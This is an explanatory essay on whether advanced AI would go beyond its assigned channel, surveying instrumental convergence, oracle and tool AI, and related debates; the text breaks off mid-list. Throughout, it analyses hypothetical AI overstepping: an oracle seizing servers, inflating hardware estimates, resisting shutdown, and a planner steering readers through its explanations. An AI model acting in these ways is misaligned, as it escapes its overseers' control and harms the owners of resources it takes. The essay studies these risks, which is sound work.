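# Whether an advanced AI would act beyond its assigned channel without being given a goal to do so

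## What it would mean for an AI to go beyond its assigned channel

Developers build many AI systems for one bounded job. A chatbot answers questions, a forecasting model puts probabilities on future events, and a navigation program suggests a route. A person then decides what to do with the output. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, have argued since at least the 2000s about whether a far more capable system of this kind would keep to its job. Some expect it would start to influence the world in ways nobody requested. Others think this expectation wrongly attributes animal drives to software.

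In September 2022, Shmi, a user of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this argument takes place, asked why an AI would "have needs/wants/desires to do anything at all" if nobody had made a request. Shmi agreed with pessimists that AI would surpass people at reasoning, could escape any enclosure people designed, and might do great damage while carrying out a drastic request. The post drew ten answers and a long argument, much of which came from people using the same words for different things.

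### Channels, oracles, tools and agents

An AI system's assigned channel is the set of outputs through which its developers intend it to affect the world, such as answers on a screen or a fixed set of software tools. A system acts beyond its channel if it influences the world through other outputs, or if it uses its assigned outputs to steer people or events instead of informing people.

This definition depends on what the developers intended, and it more or less has to. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered a proposal to forbid an AI any effect on the world except through its conversation with the programmers, with a penalty of infinite negative utility (utility is the score by which a system ranks outcomes). No physical machine could comply, because electrons move through its transistors and its hard drive spins, and these motions disturb matter outside the case by minute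 amounts that chaotic physics can magnify. Every action would therefore score minus infinity, leaving the system no basis for choosing among them. A spinning disk should not count as overstepping, so somebody has to specify which effects do, and Yudkowsky's point was that "the way the programmers meant them" is hard to write into a machine.

An oracle is an AI whose only assigned output is answers to questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A tool AI computes and displays options or plans and leaves every action to a person. An agent chooses and carries out actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* points out that a user can easily turn a good planning tool into an agent by telling it to keep finding actions that make some goal more likely, and to execute them. That is a serious problem, but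 it differs from Shmi's because somebody has supplied the goal.

Writers disagree about whether an oracle has a goal. The introductory text *Why can't we just build an "oracle AI" whose only goal is to answer questions?* says that an oracle pursues the bounded, short-term goal of answering questions, whereas a tool AI simply outputs advice and its designers do not think in terms of goals. The LessWrong entry says that only "true" oracles are goal-directed. Its goalless kinds are advisors that compute what people ought to do, question-answerers, and predictors that turn a body of data into a probability distribution over future data. The entry does not count these goalless systems as AIs, which settles Shmi's question by definition. In the cases that follow, "oracle" describes a system's output, whether or not the system has a goal.

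A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else, as a person saves money to buy a house. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, serve most final goals, so systems built for very different purposes are likely to pursue them. This is the best-known reason for expecting an AI to do more than anyone asked, and the case of an oracle asked to settle a mathematical conjecture illustrates the full argument.

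### Four ways to overstep

"Acting beyond the channel" covers at least four kinds of behaviour:

- The system acts when nobody has asked it anything. A chatbot with no open conversation starts sending emails.
- It steers people through the answers themselves. A forecaster chooses, among several forecasts it could defend, the one whose publication will make it come true.
- It completes the assigned task by means that nobody assigned. A program asked for a proof takes over other people's computers to search faster.
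- It pursues something unrelated to the task. A translation system copies itself to an outside server, and the copy does nothing for the translation.

A precaution against one of these may do nothing about another. Cutting the network cable stops the AI from sending emails or taking over computers, but the forecaster can still pick its forecast.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry observes in *What Does AI Want?* that present systems will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. One of the people who answered Shmi said much the same: nobody expects DALL-E, an image generator, to develop wants while it lies unused on a hard disk. This is a good reply to the fear that a chatbot will start sending emails unprompted, since a bare model computes nothing until it receives an input. It has little bearing on steering or on unassigned means, both of which can happen after somebody makes an ordinary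 request. The idea of an unprompted action also becomes less clear when an agent works for days on a single instruction, because its thousandth step is prompted in one sense, though no person asked for that step.

The discussion in Shmi's thread slid from one kind to another. A respondent imagined a robot that must cross an obstacle course and map a building site. To avoid giving its software goals, the developers train it only to predict how people perform the task, then have it act out the good performances. People choose their movements by what those movements will achieve, so software that predicts them well may end up running the same sort of calculation. In a place where the robot is strong enough to punch through walls, it might do so. Shmi could see why the software would simulate a robot crossing the course, but not why it would walk the robot across unasked. The respondent agreed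 that the argument did not show this. It concerned what the system does when somebody switches it on in unfamiliar surroundings, which was close to the opposite of Shmi's question.

Leaving the channel is also distinct from causing harm. Shmi suggested MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, as an example of an accidental "want". MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down against the pilots' efforts, with terrible consequences, but it stayed within its channel because it moved only the part of the tail that Boeing had given it to move. An assistant that buys its user a convenient train ticket without being told to has left its channel, though the user may well be pleased.

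### Three readings of "without being given a goal"

The plainest reading of "without being given a goal to do so" is that the system has no goals of any kind. Yudkowsky reports that people who reinvent the idea of an oracle usually begin by saying it "wouldn't need any goals at all", because it would just answer questions. He replies that correct answers are a tiny fraction of possible outputs, so something in the system has to select them and decide what information to gather and how to reason about it. People overlook this selection because their own feels effortless. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't notice wanting anything, although the reply depended on wanting to answer, having bought a watch to tell the time, and having learned in infancy to turn their head.

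The argument is sound, but how much it proves depends on what one means by "goal". It establishes that a competent oracle contains strong pressure towards good answers. A further argument is needed to show that this pressure extends beyond the answers to the computers or people that could improve them. A critic on the same forum objected that a question-answering system has subtasks rather than subgoals, and that the difference is more than verbal. Yudkowsky allows readers to quibble over terminology, and he says explicitly that he is not claiming an oracle is impossible to build. He claims that confining one to answering questions, in the sense its programmers intend, is itself a large and unsolved technical problem.

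On another reading, the system does have a goal, but the goal concerns only its answer. Whether the goal is really that limited can depend on a detail of wording. One reply to Shmi held that an oracle's basic drive is accuracy, which it could achieve either by fitting its answer to the future or by changing the future to fit its answer. A sufficiently capable oracle might give statements too vague to fail, or influence its listeners to produce a simple, predictable world in which its statement holds. Shmi doubted this and wanted to see tests on machine-learning systems. The doubt is reasonable, because the reply assumes that the objective scores the eventual state of the world and that the system can gain by changing it. A myopic objective, which counts only the current answer or episode, would give no credit for arranging the future. It would still need to be shown that training on such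 an objective produces a system that behaves myopically.

On the remaining reading, the system has an explicit task but no instruction to go beyond its assigned channel. Most of the well-known warnings are about this case, and people who dismiss them often have one of the other readings in mind.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of a public exchange from 2019. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published an article arguing that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with the example of a coffee-fetching machine, which he described as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions and collects rewards. The agent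 is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent's best policy is to press the button, even though nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct.

LeCun and Zador had denied that intelligence brings a built-in drive with it. Russell agreed that no such drive was needed, and argued that a machine might take a step nobody had ordered to complete its task. The two sides' opening claims were therefore compatible. LeCun said he understood Russell's argument, but thought it would matter only in a world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared this to worrying that a carmaker might leave out the brakes. He added that a machine sent for coffee has no reason to preserve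 itself once the coffee arrives, and that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do.

Russell and LeCun still disagreed, but no longer about the question they started with. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, summed up the remaining disagreement as whether people can close the gap between the objective they write down and what they want. Russell thought they could not do it by working out the right objective in advance. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks, and Russell offered this as evidence, asking why the company had needed to stop. LeCun thought that developers would correct such mistakes when they surfaced, as they had with earlier technologies.

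The word "goal" is also ambiguous. Boudry calls it an unfortunate accident of language that the same word is used for the standing drives of evolved creatures, with their deep impulse to self-preservation, and for the narrow programmed targets of digital systems. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses the related word "aim" in a much weaker sense than "drive". A chess program aims for checkmate in that it makes choices and calculations that tend to bring checkmate about, whether or not it feels anything. Boudry can therefore deny that AI has goals, and Karnofsky can say that it aims at things, without contradicting each other. They disagree about the consequences, because Karnofsky thinks that aiming at the wrong state of the world is enough to make a system dangerous.

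### Usefulness, training and observation

People who agree on what it means to go beyond the channel may still be answering different questions. One is whether the extra action would serve the system's objective. Logic can settle this once someone has specified the objective and the available actions, as Russell did for one small model with his coffee machine. Zador disputed whether the model resembles anything real. If people would retaliate, or if other machines stood guard, attacking the human would be a poor way to get coffee. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not where one would normally look.

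Training may not produce a system that pursues the extra action, even when that action would help it succeed at its task. Preventing a shutdown would help a chess program win, since it loses the game if someone turns it off. Chess programs do not resist shutdown, because they search over moves on the board and have no representation of the switch. Eric Drexler (2025) argues more broadly in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce error on tasks such as predicting text and following instructions. The model's own persistence is not part of that objective, so he sees no basic pressure in training to create organism-like drives. One of Shmi's respondents similarly argued that people want the mathematician John von Neumann's cognitive abilities and have no reason to build in his personality.

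Several other people who replied to Shmi said that the push still comes from training. OpenAI trained its model InstructGPT first to predict text and then, by reinforcement learning, to produce answers that human raters preferred. One respondent argued that this second stage is the sort of external push that can teach a system to choose outputs by their effects, and that OpenAI applied it because it made the model more useful. Another argued that the harder the task and the more open-ended its setting, the more a system has to pick actions by their consequences and adjust when something goes wrong. Shmi accepted that a system might reason this way but asked what would make it carry out the plan without an order. The respondent replied, largely on practical grounds, that a plan covering every contingency is too long for people to use, and that people who carry out a plan one step at a time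 are slow and lose sight of where it leads. This explains why developers would hand over control, but it does not show that a system would take control without being given it.

A commenter who doubted this pictured an AI that learns to play Minecraft by copying hours of human play. It would seem to have goals within the game, but it would not have learned the idea of stopping its creators from shutting it off. The reply, also made without experimental evidence, was that a system that copies goal-directed behavior will itself act as if it had goals, and that training it to play better than the human examples may replace the copying with a real objective.

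An observation can show that a system acted beyond its assigned channel without showing why. An agent may take an unassigned step because the step served its task, because it was copying patterns in human text, or because it misread an instruction. A step based on a misreading may not have served the objective at all. The cause is similarly hard to determine in the incidents of 2026, in which agents under test acted on real organisations.

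The nine cases below differ in how wide the channel is, from bare answers to a full set of software tools, and in how far the objective reaches, from a single prediction to a task that runs for hours. They also differ in the kind of support they offer. The cases of an oracle with a conjecture to settle and a route planner that only displays its plan rest mainly on argument. The case of a small maze allows proof. There are both theory and measurements for a forecaster whose predictions change what they predict, and for recommenders and chatbots, which form one case because developers train both on people's reactions. A predictor trained so that its effects never count is a design meant to remove the incentive. In staged office dilemmas, researchers can add or remove a goal and compare the results. Personal assistants and the test agents of 2026 acted outside the laboratory, where the effects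 were real but the causes are harder to isolate.

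## An oracle asked to settle a mathematical conjecture

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, once suggested that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis might seize the planet's resources and turn them into supercomputers. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859 and nobody has yet proved or refuted. If the AI is an oracle, its assigned channel is about as narrow as a useful channel can be, because it only has to display one answer on a screen. The people who set the task say nothing about computers or the planet, so any seizure would have to come from the AI's own reasoning about how to complete it.

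Minsky's suggestion gives only the beginning and end of that reasoning. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), supplied the steps in between.

### The argument, premise by premise

Omohundro disputes the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He claims that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word, because it suggests an inner tug that willpower sometimes resists. Most people file a tax return every year because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody says they have a drive to file. The oracle's behavior is likewise better understood as a means to its goal than as an urge like hunger.

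The argument begins by assuming that the system has a goal and chooses the actions it expects to achieve that goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of his paper, Omohundro defines an intelligent system this way and adds that it makes no difference whether the system is built from neural networks or theorem provers. He also explains why a less orderly system would come to fit the definition. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off by their own standards. A theorem from economics shows that an agent is open to losses of this kind unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro expects a self-modifying system to look for and remove such weaknesses, including ones that no rival has exploited yet.

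Bostrom thinks this pressure is weaker. An agent loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs if it refuses to bet or doesn't expect anyone to offer bets that exploit them, and it avoids the effort of making them coherent. So it is safer to treat goal-directedness as an assumption about one kind of system than as a state that every system will reach.

The argument also assumes that more resources would improve the system's chances. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro observes that most goals require physical and computational resources and that more of them usually allow better outcomes. Proof search is an especially clear case, because more processors can examine more candidate proofs in an hour.

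The argument extends beyond mathematics only if these resources are useful for most other goals too. Bostrom argues that a system with mature technology could use time, space, matter and energy for almost any purpose. This premise would let an observer guess that a system would seek computing power even without knowing its goal. It isn't needed to predict what Minsky's machine would do, since that machine's goal is known.

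For the argument to hold, the system must also recognise that the resources would help it. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* points out that a program will not see computing power as useful unless it understands that it is itself a program and achieves more when it runs on more hardware. The entry allows that training can substitute for this understanding if programmers keep adding hardware and the system's results keep improving, because training may then reinforce whatever behaviour preceded the additions. In 2016 the entry judged that machine-learning programs fell well short of the required understanding. That judgement is now dated, because a present-day chatbot can explain why a proof search runs better on more processors, though being able to explain this is still some way from acting on it.

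Finally, the system must expect to gain more from the resources, judged by its own goals, than it loses in getting them. Omohundro says in his talk that a system has no prior concern about whom it hurts in getting them. Bostrom lists circumstances in which acquiring resources would still not be worthwhile. An agent whose technology can't easily acquire resources or put them to use may do better to leave them alone, and an agent that arrives late among equally powerful rivals may find nothing unclaimed. Bostrom's most dramatic predictions, such as self-copying probes that spread between galaxies, concern a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition and can get nearly anything with little effort.

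Bostrom expects five instrumental goals to result. The conjecture machine would aim to keep running until it had the answer, and to keep its goal, since a version reassigned to weather forecasting would settle no conjectures. It would also aim to reason better, to have better technology, and to acquire more resources. But Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of a trading partner, for example, and one with reliable experts to consult might not need much intelligence of its own. Intelligence can also become less useful over time, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after finding a suitable rock and fixing itself there for life.

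### What changes when the system can only answer

Omohundro illustrated his argument with a chess-playing robot that resists being unplugged, breaks into other machines and copies itself. An oracle lacks that freedom, a restriction that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They begin with the worry that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals, and note that solving this problem in general has proved harder than expected. Building an oracle is one attempt to narrow the problem. They conclude that even this approach presents considerable challenges, and they criticise various methods of controlling an oracle.

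Limiting the oracle's outputs restricts what it can do but doesn't change its goal. If that goal is to settle the conjecture and more hardware would help, the hardware would still be useful after someone removed the oracle's network connection, though it would be harder to get.

The most ordinary way for an oracle to get more computing power is to ask for it. It might report that the conjecture is still open and that ten times the computing power would probably settle it. If that is true, the oracle is informing people and stays within its channel, but it leaves the channel if it inflates the estimate to get the hardware approved. It might also hand over a long proof with a program that checks the proof but might do other things as well.

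Restricting the oracle to "yes" and "no" gives only limited protection, because a person can still recover any program from it by asking whether the first bit is 1, then whether the second bit is 1, and so on. The restriction still has some value, since someone would have to keep asking for a million questions to recover a program of a million bits. In general, confinement makes an attempt to gain resources more likely to fail.

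### A worked example

Suppose an oracle must say whether a conjecture is true. It scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or none. Its probability of being right is 0.60 if it answers now and 0.95 if it first gets far more computing power. An attempt to get that power fails with probability 0.2, in which case the operators notice and switch the oracle off before it answers. The figures are invented, but the structure follows the argument above.

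If the oracle answers now, its expected score is 0.60. If it tries to gain more power, it has a 0.8 chance of success and an expected score of 0.95 if it succeeds, so its overall expected score is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. An oracle that only maximizes its expected score will therefore try. Answering now would be better if the probability of failure were above 1 − 0.60/0.95, or about 0.37.

The oracle is deterred only by the prospect of losing its chance to answer. If a failed attempt carried no penalty and the oracle could still give its 0.60 answer afterwards, trying would be worth 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.60, which is 0.88. Trying would then be better than answering unless failure were certain. So if operators block an intrusion and let the oracle carry on with its work, it has no reason to stop trying.

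The incentive also shrinks as the oracle gets better at answering the question. If it could answer now with a 0.90 probability of being right, a failure risk of just over 0.05 would deter it from seeking extra hardware. Greater ability has opposing effects on the incentive, since a more capable oracle needs extra hardware less but is more likely to get it.

Suppose the developers change the goal to "the best answer computable with the resources given". The oracle then scores 1 if it delivers the best answer its own hardware can produce in the time allowed, even if that answer is a guess that turns out to be wrong. If it can do this reliably, answering now scores 1. Extra machines cannot raise the score, because an answer that depends on them is not one the original hardware could have computed. Trying to get them has an expected score of 0.8, since there is still a 0.2 chance of being switched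 off. If the attempt carried no risk, both options would score 1, and the oracle would have no reason to prefer either.

The incentive has disappeared without anyone having to strengthen the containment or impose a penalty. The drawback is that users receive the answer that is right 60 percent of the time. They can still buy more hardware themselves and ask again.

The developers could instead keep the original goal and add a second value. Suppose the oracle subtracts an amount *h* from its score whenever it tries to take over other people's computers, because of the harm this does them. Trying is now worth 0.76 − *h* and not trying is worth 0.60, so the oracle leaves the computers alone if *h* exceeds 0.16, about a sixth of the value it places on a correct answer. If the takeover were certain to succeed, *h* would have to exceed 0.35. It would never have to exceed 0.40, because a takeover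 can raise the oracle's chance of being right by at most that much, from 0.60 to 1.

That ceiling exists because a correct answer is worth only 1. Bostrom also imagines an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, and its score has no ceiling. If each digit counts for 1 and a stolen data centre would yield a trillion more digits, a scruple worth 0.40, or even a million, makes no practical difference. Settling the Riemann hypothesis is in this respect a much milder case than the endless tasks writers often group it with.

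### Whether the question uses up the goal

LeCun's remark that a coffee machine has nothing left to protect once the coffee arrives seems to apply even better to an oracle, whose goal concerns one question. Once the oracle has answered, it can't raise its score any further, so it has no reason to survive or to gather anything.

Limiting the oracle's goal to the present question doesn't solve the problem Minsky described, because his machine seizes the computers before it has an answer. The incentive to seize them ends sooner but is just as strong, since the calculation that gave 0.76 involved no future questions. A short deadline would help more, because an oracle with one minute to reply has little chance of acquiring a data centre in time.

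Bostrom argues that an agent can find more to do even after finishing its task. He imagines an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be perfectly certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it can always run another test and acquire more resources for testing. This argument assumes that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent. An oracle that is 99.9 percent sure of its proof can add at most 0.001 to its chance of being right by checking further. If being switched off meant losing the answer, a shutdown risk of slightly more than one in a thousand would outweigh that gain. A very faint dislike of harming people would also outweigh it. The paperclip example shows that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect a takeover from an agent that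 has anything to lose.

A stronger reply is that people may think they have given the oracle a goal about one answer when the goal refers to something that lasts. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it can increase the number directly, without playing chess. Tampering with the register gains it nothing if its utility depends on winning actual games.

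The wording of an oracle's goal has similar consequences. If the goal is for a register to keep showing "correct", the oracle has a reason to guard the register after it has answered. If the goal is for mathematicians to accept the true answer, the oracle has a reason to keep persuading them after it prints the answer. If the goal is to give as many correct answers as possible over its working life, the oracle gains by staying switched on and by nudging people towards easy questions. It can't make a mathematical answer true by announcing it, as a forecaster sometimes can with a prediction. The oracle's goal ends with the answer only if the goal concerns this one output, judged as it stands when the oracle produces it.

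Limits on resources can fail in the same way, because "the best answer computable with the resources given" depends on what counts as given. If that includes every machine the operating system allows the oracle to reach, the oracle must use all of them to get its reward of 1, including a neighbour's badly protected server. Doubt can also bring back the incentive. If the oracle is only 90 percent sure that it has found the best answer its hardware allows, and outside machines could raise this to 99 percent, it has a reason to use them, though a failure risk of about 9 percent would be enough to deter it.

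Omohundro is pessimistic about limits in general. He predicts that a system given a kind of revulsion at altering its own code would build proxy agents to run the altered computations, or add a new layer of software and alter that. This is plausible when the system still stands to gain from the alteration and the revulsion covers only one way of making it, but it does not follow that every limit fails. An oracle with the amended goal, properly specified, gains nothing from extra hardware and so has no reason to look for a way round the limit. LessWrong's *Basic AI drives* likewise mentions goals that would restrict a system's growth, such as using as few resources as possible. Instrumental convergence therefore has exceptions, and designers can aim for them, but they would have to specify the limit correctly and then get a trained system to adopt it.

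### Power that would help, and power that an agent pursues

So far the oracle has done whatever scores highest. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual statement of the instrumental convergence thesis moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. Bostrom's version says that certain instrumental values would make success more likely for a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit.

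Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise these values, but he would not abandon them even for a large gain.

Likewise, in the numerical example, comparing 0.76 with 0.60 establishes Goal Realization for this oracle, but it establishes Goal Pursuit only if *h* is below 0.16, and nothing about the conjecture or the hardware determines *h*. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduced each drive to a conditional about chess. He wrote that if your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, then "you should try to get more resources". This is sound advice for a player who cares only about chess, but it leaves out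 a consideration for a player who also cares about the owners of the resources.

Thorstad adds a third and much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many intelligent agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the argument that humanity faces extinction or subjugation needs this claim, and that the argument's defenders have not established it. He makes the same complaint about attempts to prove that optimal agents seek power.

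A defender of Omohundro and Bostrom can reply that an AI can overstep without causing anything close to a catastrophe. An oracle that quietly uses a university's idle servers overnight has left its assigned channel without harming humanity. Thorstad's paper allows for such limited overstepping. He remarks that most people, himself included, sometimes pursue money. He also accepts that training will produce some misdirected goals and that some of them will go undetected.

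The defender can also ask where the oracle's scruples would come from. Thorstad's own came from being human and growing up among other people. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a machine that is brilliant at mathematics need not care about the owners of the servers. The thesis only concerns what is possible. To argue that developers are likely to build such a machine, defenders point to two ways in which training goes wrong, and Thorstad reports examples of both.

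In reward misspecification, developers reward something that differs from what they want. One system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. It learned to turn the red brick upside down, which raised that face without stacking the bricks. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

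Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. He tested this with Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with that one aim, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

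The refusal is evidence that the model can recognise the harm and that this affects what it writes when asked. It is weaker evidence about what a similar system would do several hours into a difficult task, when nobody has asked about harm and a quicker method is available. Thorstad insists that Goal Pursuit is a claim about what agents will do, so a model's account of what it would do cannot settle it.

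How strong a scruple needs to be also depends on the goal it restrains. Thorstad describes two ways an agent could be misaligned badly enough to matter. It might give human disempowerment far too little negative weight, or it might value another goal so highly that what it could achieve outweighs even a proper negative weight on disempowerment. Only the first could affect the conjecture oracle, because it can gain at most 0.40. Developers would need to train in only a moderate concern for other people and check that it holds up under pressure. With a goal like calculating pi, where the possible gain keeps growing, they would need a scruple that grows with it or a rule that the agent won't break for any number of digits.

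## A route planner that only displays its plan

Omohundro's argument assumes a system that has goals and acts on them. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that this assumption was the point in dispute. He made the objection in a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation now called MIRI, where Yudkowsky worked. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces it. Karnofsky argued that practically all existing software can compute an answer, show it to somebody and stop, and he expected very intelligent software to work the same way.

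Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. The program optimises the score of a route, and its assigned channel is the display. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because it does not try to make its users do anything.

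### Two programs with the same first step

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed body of data *D*. The agent then carries out *A*, while the tool tells a person what *A* is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can make the program summarise the result instead of acting on it. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidate answers with their scores.

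The tool contains no instruction to make *P* large in the world, so Karnofsky thought describing it as wanting something was a category error. The oracles he had read about, by contrast, had goals and were either trapped in a box or carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deliberately misrepresent its results.

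Some people had argued to him that a good planner needs fresh data, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool treats *D* as fixed. If more data would help, it displays a proposal for collecting them, and a person decides whether to go ahead. Once a type of proposal had proved safe, people could stop reviewing proposals of that type. The machine would then take some actions without review, but only because people had decided to let it.

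The argument for instrumental convergence still applies to such a tool, but only to the contents of its plans. If extra computing power helps to settle a conjecture, a planner asked how to settle one may rank "take over these servers" first. An agent would act on that ranking and break into the servers, while the tool only displays the plan, which the reader can reject. Much of the tool's safety therefore depends on how well the reader can judge its plans.

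### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied later that year that a planner of this kind might be the best design, but that it does not avoid the hard problems.

He began with how the tool ranks outcomes. In Karnofsky's code sketch of the program, one function turns the user's request into a measure of how good an outcome is, another predicts the outcome of an action, and a loop tries every possible action and reports the best. Somebody therefore has to make that measure match what the user cares about, just as they would for an agent. Travel time is usually good enough for a car journey, but no such ready measure exists for curing a disease or ending a war.

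The loop is also impossible to run on hard problems. Even Google Maps does not check every route, and Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how quickly exhaustive search fails. Counting the moves in a given solution is easy, but by his account mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. On a harder problem, a planner will display a good plan that its shortcuts happened to find, so the plan depends on the search method as well as the user's wishes. To outdo people, the planner would also have to invent its own methods and write its own programs, which would make it much less familiar than a route finder.

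If the planner only displays its plan, somebody has to check it. A driver can see that a route crosses a closed bridge. But when Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommended a pawn move, the recommendation came from a search tree with billions of branches, too many for a person to check. Similarly, a planner might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, and scientists might be unable to verify that the protein folds as predicted. If they approved the plan anyway, they would be relying on trust in the planner.

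Yudkowsky thought the obvious repair, requiring plans that people can understand, would create a new problem, because the program would also need a criterion for choosing among explanations. He adapted an example from a LessWrong commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner reports that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. A criterion that rewards accurate predictions does not rule this out. A criterion that rewards only good outcomes would favour a false report whenever it led the reader to a better result. One that rewards the reader's happiness would favour talking the reader into taking drugs.

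In all these examples, the program predicts how the reader will react to each possible display and uses that prediction to choose one. Karnofsky's tool instead ranks the actions open to the user and formats the results as a summary. The examples therefore show that a tempting improvement, choosing explanations by their effects, would make the display a way to steer the user, but they don't show that every planner manipulates people. Designers can decline the improvement, but then people will understand fewer of the plans they approve.

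Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a good display could explain. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers regularly build usable displays for software whose internal workings nobody could follow by hand. Yudkowsky gave as a counterexample the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to say why it made any particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of finding out.

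Karnofsky later moved towards Yudkowsky's view. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from 2016, he explained that deep learning and reinforcement learning seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He also thought reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He had not given up on tools, but saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. He changed his mind partly because he found that AI researchers weren't using the tool argument. He had supposed that they ignored MIRI's warnings because they had something like it in mind. The finding undermined his guess about the researchers, but it is only weak evidence about whether the argument is right.

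### What happens when people follow the plan

A displayed plan changes the world once somebody carries it out. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern pointed out that people who ask for driving directions mean to drive. When enough drivers follow the directions, they become what he calls "appendages" of the program, and traffic patterns change. He mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new route makes everyone's journey slower because each driver takes it.

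Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A navigation program then finds a side street that joins the two narrow stretches and bypasses both wide ones. The side street takes almost no time to drive, so the first driver to use it gets across in about 40 minutes. Soon everybody uses it, so both narrow stretches carry all 4,000 cars and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back, because either old route would now take 85 minutes.

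The program has made every driver's trip 15 minutes longer, although each route it displayed was the quickest one open to that driver. It influenced the traffic without steering it, because it did not choose any route for its effect on the traffic. If the company scored the program on average travel time across the city, and the program could predict which drivers would follow its routes, it could raise its score by steering traffic, telling some drivers that a slower road was the fastest.

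A planner's influence also depends on what people build from its output. However capable a route planner becomes, it cannot move a restaurant closer by displaying directions to it. It could have much more influence by displaying a circuit diagram or control code for a robot, because the builders may include a function they haven't noticed. People who build such things without understanding them play roughly the same role as a robot arm controlled by the planner.

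*Tools want to become agents* argues that the planner may be the most effective resource its owner has, so the best plan for many tasks may be to let the planner carry them out. A tool that works perfectly would then recommend that its owner turn it into an agent, because that would be good advice by the owner's own criterion. The owner would still have to accept the recommendation.

### Whether planning implies pursuing goals

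Katja Grace (2021) describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. On Karnofsky's account, a tool plans but does not behave this way. Results known as coherence arguments seem to show that a sufficiently intelligent system would have to be goal-directed.

The best-known result is a theorem by John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles and meets four conditions:

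- It can compare any two gambles.
- It never ranks gambles in a circle.
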